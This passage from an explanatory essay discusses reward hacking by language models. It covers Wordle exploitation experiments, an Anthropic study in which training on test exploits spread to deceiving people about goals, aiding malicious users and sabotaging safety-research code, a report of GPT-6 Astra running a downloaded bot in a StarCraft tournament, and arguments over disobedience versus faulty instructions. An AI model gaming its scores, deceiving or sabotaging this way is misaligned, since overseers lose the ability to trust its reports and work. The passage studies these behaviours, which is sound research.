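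Prohibition had a clearer effect. All five models exploited less when told to follow the rules, and even less when explicitly forbidden to use exploits, though some exploitation remained.

In a longer Wordle experiment, models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The paper calls this addictive, which goes beyond the evidence. Remembering where the answer is makes the next game easier, and any useful discovery would produce the same pattern.

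### When exploitation spreads

Learning to exploit rewards in training may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave a language model information about ways to exploit programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those exploits earned reward. As the model learned to use them, it also became more likely to do things the training hadn't rewarded: deceive people about its goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research.

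Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model learns a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. But another of Anthropic's results suggests that the meaning of the exploit matters too. When Anthropic told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. If learning to satisfy the evaluator were the whole explanation, the wording should have made less difference.

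The experiment shows that misbehaviour can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training. The researchers chose tasks they knew the model could exploit and told it about the exploits beforehand. Even so, a designer can't assume that a flawed score for one task will affect only that task.

### Disobedience, compliance or a faulty instruction

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, a language model can usually explain what the designer wanted, which makes it less clear how to describe an exploit. For example, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra downloaded a leading human-written bot and ran it during a StarCraft tournament. Observers disagreed about whether this was cheating or resourcefulness.

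One can argue that a model disobeys when it uses an exploit, because instructions rely on shared understanding. An owner who tells a shop manager to maximise profit doesn't list every kind of fraud to avoid. A manager who cheats customers, knowing the owner wouldn't want it, hasn't done what the owner asked. On this view, a model that understands the intention has a duty to follow it. The argument is strongest when the model uses an exploit despite explicit instructions not to.

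The case for compliance starts with the instructions. Andon Labs states that it clarified the scoring so that agents "know exactly what to optimize for", so a model that gives up money to be fair to a simulated supplier does worse by the only criterion it was given. Bluffing is legitimate in many games, and a model that replaces its instructions with its own guess about their purpose will sometimes guess wrong. It might also reject an unusual move like AlphaGo's Move 37 because nobody seemed to want it. But obeying the designer doesn't settle what the model owes to people who never agreed to the scoring rule, such as a real customer waiting for a refund.

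The instruction itself may be at fault, since the designer chose the words and can change them. All five models exploited less under stricter rules, which supports this view, as does Anthropic's finding that a change of wording in training could limit the spread of misbehaviour. But designers can't foresee every exploit, so some gaps will remain however carefully they write.

These descriptions can each fit a different part of the same case. To help separate them, the designer can add the missing rule and run the model again. If the exploit stops, the original instruction was probably at fault. If it continues, and the model understood the rule, disobedience is the better description. By this test, the planted shortcuts revealed both faulty instructions and disobedience.

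A new instruction is less reliable if the designer also trains the model on the old score. If Andon Labs' instructions required honesty but a developer trained the model only on its bank balance, every profitable, undetected lie would earn reward. The model would be learning to ignore the instruction.
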